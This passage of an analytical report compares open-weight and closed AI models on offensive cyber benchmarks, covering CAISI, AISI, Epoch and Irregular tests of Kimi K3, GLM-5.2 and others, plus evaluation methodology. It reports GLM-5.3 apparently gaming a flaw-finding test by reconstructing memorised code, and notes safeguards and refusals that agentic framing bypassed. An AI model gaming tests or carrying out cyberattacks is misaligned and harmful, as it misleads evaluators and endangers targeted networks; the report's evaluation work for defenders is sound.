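Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the values that best explain all the recorded successes and failures. Solving tasks that most other models fail raises a model's estimated ability more than its raw percentage would suggest. The method can also compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

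CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 points meaning tenfold odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the formula for the ratio between two models is

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, the scale implies a success rate of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, from August 2025.

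The individual results were much less even than a single score suggests:

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
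| GPQA-Diamond | natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was well behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI's findings differ greatly from those in DeepSeek's own technical report. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Given CAISI's remit, an unsympathetic reader could suspect it of choosing benchmarks that make a Chinese model look bad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. Two of them, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, are also not public, so a model is less likely to have seen the tasks in training.

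Choosing the set in advance answers the criticism that results were picked after the fact, but the set can still favour some models. Keeping PortBench private protects it from leaking into training data, but people outside CAISI can't rerun the test and have to take its score on trust.

A wrong setting could also have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores, since CAISI hosted the model on servers it rented. To check for this, CAISI reproduced the result that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This is good evidence that the model itself was working properly, but weaker evidence that CAISI ran the hacking and programming tests properly, where a model also depends on its harness and tools.

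In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also argue against measuring all past models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is the product of a particular era. Old tests become too easy to separate new models, as the mathematics scores above show. CAISI's method partly addresses this objection. Its chart of progress uses results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and the models that took both old and new tests link the two. But the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability in every field. CAISI says it chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well.

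The most serious limitation for judging cyber risk is that hacking made up only a fifth of the total. In May, CAISI tested hacking with one benchmark of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, but it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated the full score from those. Defenders can therefore infer rather little about hacking from an eight-month lag in general ability.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted a separate scale for hacking, using ExploitBench, the capture-the-flag archive, and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The lag was longer in general ability, where GLM-5.2 was similar only to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

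On its narrow tasks, AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The two bodies used largely different tests, so their agreement makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 more convincing than either result alone. The models' overall scores were similar, but GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the capture-the-flag archive, while CAISI had recorded 46% for Opus 4.6 in May.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

AISI and CAISI run their own tests, whereas Epoch AI builds its cyber index from results that other organisations have published. In June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the index drew on about fifteen sources. They included AISI's narrow tasks (each difficulty level counted as a separate benchmark), AISI's ranges, CyberGym, ExploitBench, tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a test of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on some cryptocurrency networks). Epoch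 combined the scores using a version of the method behind its general index.

Using so many sources makes the result less dependent on one tester's choices, but the scores were not all measured the same way. Most count a single attempt, whereas some of OpenAI's count a success if any of 12 or 16 attempts worked. Epoch read several values off published charts. It also corrected for tasks that may be impossible. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to turn 898 real flaws into working exploits, but its creators estimated that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. Without such a correction, a model close to the achievable maximum would seem to have much more room to improve than it does.

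The index leans heavily towards exploit development. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, and only one of the index's sources was specifically about defence. Epoch's estimates are not fully independent of AISI's, because the index includes AISI's results.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch also clarified that an early version of Mythos Preview had been close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

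In October, Epoch used the index to measure open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top-scoring open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Why the figures differ

The Decoder provides one more estimate. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking task that models can complete, put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The main estimates now look like this, with the lags for CAISI's GLM-5.2 results worked out from release dates:

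| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | at least 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general ability | 8 |
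| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber index | 6–7 |
| Lyptus Research | open models as a group | length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |

Part of the disagreement over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails may come from the choice of comparison model. AISI matched it to Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but Clark places it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If AISI had rounded down to GPT-5, its estimate of the lag would have been about eight months, the same as CAISI's.

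The lag also differs between hacking and general ability, but which is larger varies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered models up to October 2025, cited outside data that put the general lag at four to eight months, somewhat shorter than the six to ten months AISI was finding for hacking. Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern, with an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch reported that the general lag had been three months in October 2025, so it grew slightly over the period in which AISI's lag for hacking shrank.

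Token budgets also affect the comparison. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If every model gets the same budget, the measured lag changes less than the raw scores do, because a larger budget raises all the scores. But AISI found that recent models gain more from large budgets, so a small budget can hide part of a new model's lead. Equal token budgets also don't mean equal spending, because open-weight models were much cheaper to run. None of these testers retrained the open-weight models for attack before comparing them.

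*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. On December 3, its measure of general performance put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Counting from the model's interface release instead would shorten that lag by a month. This method makes sense for comparing how quickly developers make progress, but not for judging misuse.

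The estimated lag can also depend on the date of the analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that the cyber result matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Taken literally, this counts back from late October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, so the lag measured from the model's release would be shorter.

Closed models can have ambiguous release dates too. Only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview in April. A lag counted from April 7 fairly measures how long those partners had to prepare, but it overstates how long companies without access had.

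### Why the next jump may not follow the same schedule

Every lag measured in July was based on an open-weight model matching a closed model released by February 2026. No open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview, so the lag behind it was unknown and still growing. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether future open-weight models would replicate the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

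The difference in ability was large at that point. In CAISI's runs of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones toward a full exploit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the closed models without their system-level safeguards, as in the Kimi K3 tests.

The difference in ability behind a given lag also depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every D months, a lag of L months means they can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can. Lyptus estimated that the doubling time and the lag were both 5.7 months, so closed models would handle tasks twice as long. A lag of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long if the doubling time is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long if it is 8 months, AISI's older estimate. The lag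 can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows, if closed models improve fast enough.

If open-weight developers match a sudden jump within the usual few months, the ability that anyone can download also rises suddenly, and organisations that planned for gradual progress have less time than they expected. By December, AISI had evidence that the gap had stayed broadly the same while openly available models had become better at hacking.

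## July 2026: Kimi K3, tested before and after its weights were published

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, before the model's weights were released. When they tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, anyone could already download both models. Moonshot AI had opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, and it released the weights and a technical report in the last days of July. From then on, testers could run the model themselves.

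### The joint assessment

The institutes reported results from two tests. ExploitBench tests models on building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones is AISI's simulated corporate network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores, which CAISI rounded in its text.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
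|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench has 16 milestones for each flaw, or 656 in all. If every milestone counts equally, Kimi K3 reached about 211, roughly five per flaw, while the leading American models reached about 500, or twelve per flaw. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, arbitrary code execution. The test measured only what the model could do alone. A skilled person might be able to finish an exploit that the model had started.

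The institutes didn't name the leading American models, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. The unnamed models' average of 76% suggests that the comparison now included stronger models, or that the institutes had changed how they ran or scored the test. GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two publications, from 21% to 24%, though that may have been chance. If the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, Kimi K3 was also behind GPT-5.5, and open-weight models had not yet caught up with the April jump in exploit development.

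On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got about one step further on average than Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its overall average was 17 steps, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about 15, just short of halfway. The harder stages towards the end include compromising the system that builds and delivers the company's software, according to TechInformed.

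Four publicly released models, all of them closed, had completed the range in earlier tests. The strongest finished six or seven attempts out of ten. Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April. Less than four months later, a model that anyone could download had also finished, though much less reliably. It succeeded once in ten attempts, and ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate.

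Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so their scores overstate the help an ordinary customer would have got.

The results could be reassuring or worrying, depending on which models Kimi K3 is compared with. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented them as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. That is a fair reading if the question is which country's models are ahead. A company defending its network has more reason to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best hacking model that attackers could download in June. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

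### What testing through an interface prevents

The institutes ran only a selective set of tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain further. But testing a model that somebody else hosts has several general disadvantages, and most of them disappear when the weights are published.

Testing a model through a host's servers makes it hard to keep the tasks secret, because every task and the model's attempts to solve it pass through those servers. If the host is the developer, it could study the tasks or train its next model on them, and later scores on those tasks would mean little. A government tester may also have tasks that reveal unpublished flaws or its own methods, and would be unwilling to send them to a foreign company.

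This may explain some of the choice of tests for Kimi K3. ExploitBench is public, so the institutes revealed nothing new by using it. The explanation fits The Last Ones less well, because it is AISI's own range and the record of a successful run contains the whole route through the network. Either the institutes accepted exposing that route or they had an arrangement that protected the range.

AISI normally avoids testing models through the developer's own service when it can. In its July comparison of open-weight and closed models, for example, it ran the open-weight models through other providers. Other providers usually can't offer a model before its weights are released.

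Testers also have trouble knowing which model they are using when someone else hosts it. The host can add hidden instructions, filter requests, run the model at lower numerical precision to save money, or replace it with a newer version halfway through a test. Downloaded weights stay the same, and the tester controls the rest of the setup.

For Kimi K3, numerical precision is probably a smaller concern than usual. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the published weights are in a four-bit format, and the company trained the model to work at that precision. A host that used the same format would have had little reason to reduce the precision much further. Still, confirming that the hosted and published models perform alike would require running the same tests on both, and neither institute has published such a comparison for Kimi K3.

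Testers who use an interface also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or the host's filter. If Kimi K3 had refused many tasks in July, they could not have known how much of that protection would remain in a downloaded copy. But its safeguards did not stop the attempts, so the result was easier to apply to the published weights. A downloaded copy, which lacks the host's filters, should be no harder to use for an attack than the hosted version.

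In the same month, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. NIST also noted that such resistance does not secure a self-hosted copy.

Because CAISI tested Kimi K3 selectively, its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability has a wider confidence interval than its estimate for any other model. The Kimi K3 estimate uses only the 41 ExploitBench tasks and excludes the result on The Last Ones. The estimates for the other models use more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking.

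A wider interval accounts only for the chance that Kimi K3 did unusually well or badly on those 41 tasks. It doesn't show whether a model that is weak at building browser exploits is equally weak at attacking websites, breaking cryptography or reverse engineering. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had covered several cyber benchmarks as well as general ability and resistance to misuse, but it came out 22 days after that model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days. The institutes called it preliminary, but it gave defenders some information before the weights were out.

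### The August update and AISI's planned test

CAISI updated the online assessment on August 12, about two weeks after the weights release, without explaining what it had changed. The ExploitBench scores, the count of full exploits and the results on The Last Ones are the same as in press reports from July, and the assessment still describes the weights release as a future event. CAISI therefore doesn't appear to have added any tests of the published weights.

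AISI had planned a fuller test, writing in its July comparison that it intended to test Kimi K3 "on this same basis" as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were public. That would have meant running the 70 narrow tasks and probably AISI's other cyber ranges. The narrow tasks would have been especially useful because they cover the skills that ExploitBench leaves out, and would have better shown whether Kimi K3 was weak at hacking in general or mainly at building exploits for V8.

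AISI does not seem to have published that test. It next wrote about a Kimi model in December, when it covered Kimi K3.1 Pro and cited its July estimate of the lag. AISI may have tested Kimi K3 and kept the results internal, as it did with most of its open-weight tests in 2025.

The results would have lost much of their practical value by the autumn anyway, because Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking for about two months at most. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's September 17 finding that GLM-5.3 now held that position.

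### Irregular's test of a self-hosted copy

Kimi K3 is too large for ordinary computers. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), although it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 H100 processors just to store them in memory. Most people who want a private copy will have to rent servers. The licence is a smaller obstacle, because it allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and its main conditions concern companies that sell access to it or build large products with it.

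Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of the model that Irregular hosted itself. The company used three sets of tasks: self-contained technical challenges (Atomic Tasks), multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench), and open-ended vulnerability research on real targets (FrontierCyber).

Kimi K3 did well on the self-contained challenges, solving several that involved cryptography, forged certificates, browser exploits, memory errors or attacks across multiple machines. Irregular found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. It adapted public techniques, wrote its own tools, worked out why attempts had failed and checked each stage before moving on.

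Kimi K3 succeeded with browser exploits in Irregular's tests but completed none in ExploitBench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on, and a self-contained challenge can be much easier. Irregular did not publish enough detail about its browser tasks to compare them with ExploitBench's.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a CyScenarioBench scenario, and the solution was verified. It had to keep track of stolen login details, several systems and how an application worked, and to recover from repeated setbacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but had never solved a scenario. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on this set of scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved some in early 2026.

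Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models it had tested before. That may well be true, but Irregular didn't report how many attempts it made or how many scenarios the model solved, so readers can't judge how reliable it was. A first solve shows that a model can complete a scenario, but not that it does so often. For comparison, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

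Kimi K3 made progress on the real targets in FrontierCyber but had no verified solves. As with GLM-5.2, its research did not lead to a security effect that Irregular could confirm.

These tests added to what the institutes had known on July 23 by showing that a private copy of Kimi K3 could complete a multi-stage attack, so the ability did not depend on anything in Moonshot AI's service. They also provided the first published evidence about the model's open-ended research on real software, which neither of the institutes' tests had covered. Neither Irregular nor the institutes reported retraining the model for attack, so its worst case remained unmeasured.

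### Did the tests understate Kimi K3?

Some security practitioners argued online that the July assessment understated Kimi K3's capabilities. They mainly objected to the limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 tends to produce a lot of text, and they suspected that it reached the limit while it was still making progress.

That limit may allow less work than it appears to, because an agent's harness usually resends the full record of the run to the model at each turn. Once the record reaches 200,000 tokens, another 500 turns use up 100 million. Many providers store this repeated text and charge less for it. One practitioner said that AISI counted the repeated text in full, and that AISI's budget was therefore comparable to about 5 million tokens in some other tests.

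The complaint has some support. AISI itself thought its July comparison had probably understated open-weight models slightly. Irregular thought open-weight models differed from closed ones less in basic security knowledge than in reliability and efficiency over long tasks. A token limit would penalise a model that knows enough but works inefficiently.

An attacker can also raise the limit. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. It gave no figure for Kimi K3, but unless that model was far more expensive than these, a criminal group could easily have paid for several times the institutes' budget.

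A token limit can't explain the whole gap, however. In its standard form, ExploitBench limits turns rather than tokens, so a wordy model is at less of a disadvantage. Kimi K3 still completed no exploits, while the leading American models completed 20 on average.

One practitioner, judging from experience, ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.8 and below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institutes' results. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location, so a model could be good at finding flaws and still score badly. The closest published test of that possibility is Irregular's work on real targets, where Kimi K3 made progress but didn't finish anything.

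The practitioners are probably right that the July scores were too low, at least on The Last Ones. Nobody has published a run with a larger budget or a harness built for Kimi K3, so there is no good estimate of the shortfall.

### The distillation explanation

The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so Claude's answers would contain a lot of general knowledge and programming but few advanced exploits. A model trained on them might then do well on ordinary benchmarks and poorly on ExploitBench.

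The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It depends on an accusation about how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which the institutes did not test because they examined only what the model could do. The Decoder saw support in the American models' strong results with their safeguards off, which show that these models have abilities the public can hardly reach. But the American models would have those abilities whether or not anyone had distilled them.

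The contrast between Kimi K3's general ability and its hacking ability is also less sharp than some benchmark scores suggest. By Moonshot AI's figures, Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores that close to the maximum can hide large differences in ability. On CritPt, a much harder set of research-level physics problems, Kimi K3 scored 23.4%, against 28.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters against hacking requests can't explain a gap in physics. Kimi K3's weaker hacking results may be partly because it falls further behind as tasks get harder.

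Kimi K3 got more than 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's score in physics, but only about 42% of the leading models' score on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. Possible reasons include a shortage of hacking examples in its training and a decision by Moonshot AI to put less effort into training for security tasks. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations from test scores.

If the explanation were correct, it would reassure defenders only briefly. A developer can teach a model hacking without Claude's answers, because a model can also learn from its own successful attempts, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges.

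## What testers can do once they hold the weights

After downloading a model, testers first have to get their copy working properly, which is harder than it sounds. They can then compare it with other models on standard tests, try to get it to perform better, and finally retrain it or examine what happens inside it.

### Running the copy correctly

The download consists of files of numbers. To run them as a model, testers need enough processors to hold them, software that does the calculations (a serving engine), and the prompt format the developer used in training. They also choose a numerical precision (how many bits the computer uses for each weight). Lower precision saves memory but can change the model's answers.

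To test GLM-5.2, CAISI rented cloud servers with three types of high-end processor and copied Z.ai's recommended settings, including those for answer length and for randomness in the choice of words. It ran an 8-bit version of the model instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to use the 8-bit version for its own customers. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt that Z.ai supplied.

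Other mistakes lower scores more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model scored 78.47% on reference software but only 61.87% on Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Much of the difference came from hidden changes to the prompt or to the way the software picks words. For example, Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the text even when the user had set it to leave the prompt unchanged.

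*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one Qwen model's multiple-choice scores varied by 56 percentage points across prompt formats and scoring methods, though compatible setups agreed within two points. A limit on answer length can also cut a model off before it finishes, and the grader then marks the answer wrong. Such errors mostly make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when a tester's job is to warn defenders.

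The effect of precision is less predictable. *HindsightBench* (2026) compared 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit copies of another Qwen model on a test unrelated to hacking. Relative to the 8-bit reference, the 4-bit copy's results were stable, but the 16-bit copy's differed on one measure. Testers therefore can't assume that more bits make a copy closer to the version the developer's customers use.

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong settings. It then found that other companies' copies of its models often performed differently from its own service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the remedy, a set of checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which the company published alongside Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

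The verifier first confirms that the settings are right, then runs benchmarks that expose particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross errors, and a second test covers a wider range of visual inputs. Long mathematics problems expose memory faults and compression losses that don't show up in short answers. A tool test checks whether the model calls a tool when it should and formats the request correctly. The last check is a full programming task, which Moonshot AI hasn't released because it depends on a special test environment. All the tests together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a tester who has the hardware could finish in a day, though a bigger model could take longer.

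The tool test is probably the most important one for hacking, because one badly formatted command can make a long attack fail. CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's scores on two sets of science and mathematics questions. Neither this check nor its check on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered tool use.

A more sensitive method compares a hosted copy with a trusted one token by token. *DiFR* (2025) tested several companies' versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each, and found that some matched the trusted copy much more closely than others. A mismatch can come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference in prompt format, so testers need to investigate to find the cause. The variation among hosted copies is a good reason for testers to run their own. *Token Arena* (2026) found that 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b differed by up to 9.5 points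 on a single mathematics test.

Readers can judge a result only if the testers publish these choices. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes the exact version of the weights, the software and any non-default settings, the prompt format and the margin of error. None of the sources it reviewed reported every item.

### Standard tests and quick rankings

Once the copy works, testers run benchmarks already used on other models so they can compare the new model with them. This takes days to a few weeks. It may also produce the model's first hacking scores. Z.ai, for example, published none of its own for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

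How models rank depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July figures, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the capture-the-flag archive and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, a gap that testers would have missed if they had run only the archive.

A public test can also overstate the ability of a model that has seen similar material in training. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored within four points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so prior exposure may explain only part of why the gap is wider on PortBench.

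*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) provides more direct evidence of this problem in hacking. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts were reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory may distort models' absolute scores more than their ranking.

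Testing refusals only with single chat requests can also make a model seem far more cautious than it is. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests of this kind to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, it never refused.

Token budgets need care as well, because testers count tokens differently. AISI counts every token the model reads or writes. On the capture-the-flag archive, CAISI allows one million weighted tokens, using this formula:

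weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the harness sends it to the model. Suppose a run uses 2.5 million tokens by AISI's count. The model writes 100,000 of them and reads 2.4 million, of which 300,000 are new. The weighted total is 100,000 + 69,000 + 48,000 = 217,000. In this example, CAISI's limit of one million allows a much longer run than AISI's limit of 2.5 million.

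### Larger budgets and better harnesses

AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides the clearest evidence of how much a larger token budget improves performance. It estimates that, on AISI's narrow tests, the strongest models have an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

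The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have shown almost nothing about which models could finish it.

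Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising at the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses this measure:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 61.5% with 50 million, its success rate is rising by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in token budget (1.5 / log₁₀ 2). On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models in the study were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

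The study counts a model as improving if the slope is at least one point per tenfold increase in the token budget. That threshold is low, since doubling the budget at that rate adds only 0.3 points. All ten models were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and open-weight models may use extra tokens less well.

There is less evidence on the effect of harnesses. AISI and Irregular could not separate it from the effect of the model in their joint experiments on token budgets. Wei and colleagues had found in 2025 that an open-weight model solved many more school-level challenges when it could rewrite its own instructions, but nobody knows how well that finding applies to harder targets.

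A harness can also combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ten break-in scenarios with 5 million and 25 million tokens. The model was weaker on its own than GLM-5.1, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, but it approached the scenarios differently, so using the two together increased what open-weight models could do. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together as the unit of risk. This is a sensible way to estimate danger, but testing one complete system shows little about what others could build around the same weights.

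Extra attempts cost money, and Irregular has proposed a simple way to account for it:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If a run costs $46 and one run in ten succeeds, each success costs $460. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls and then rises as the budget for each run grows, because very short runs almost never succeed and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical choice for an attacker who pays for computing. The model can do more with a larger budget, though, because it solves some hard tasks only in longer, less economical runs.

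This work has no natural end, so AISI is trying to define a minimum useful budget by checking when a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows. If testers try many harnesses on the same tasks and report the best score, part of the gain is luck. Testers can avoid this by tuning the harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. If they tune the harness for only one model, that model's score can no longer be compared fairly with the others.

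### What ten attempts can show

AISI's usual ten attempts at The Last Ones give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For s successes in n attempts, with p = s/n, it runs between these two values:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

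| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 7 in 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 6–17% |

Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts in July 2026, and the strongest closed model finished it in seven of ten. The confidence intervals for their success rates meet at about 40%, but a direct comparison is more informative. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the closed model was very probably better. Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether a model with seven successes is better than one with six.

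The uncertainty matters even more when an attacker can start again after a failure. One success in ten test runs is compatible with true success rates of both 2% and 40%. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 18% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher one.

A hundred attempts would narrow the estimate considerably. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, they would cost about $4,600, which a government institute can afford for one model on one cyber range. The cost rises quickly with more models, more ranges and larger budgets per attempt.

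A score of zero leaves room for doubt too. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If its true rate were p on every flaw, it would fail all 41 with probability (1 − p)⁴¹. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 7%, so rates up to 7% remain plausible. (The two-sided Wilson interval is a little wider and reaches 9%.)

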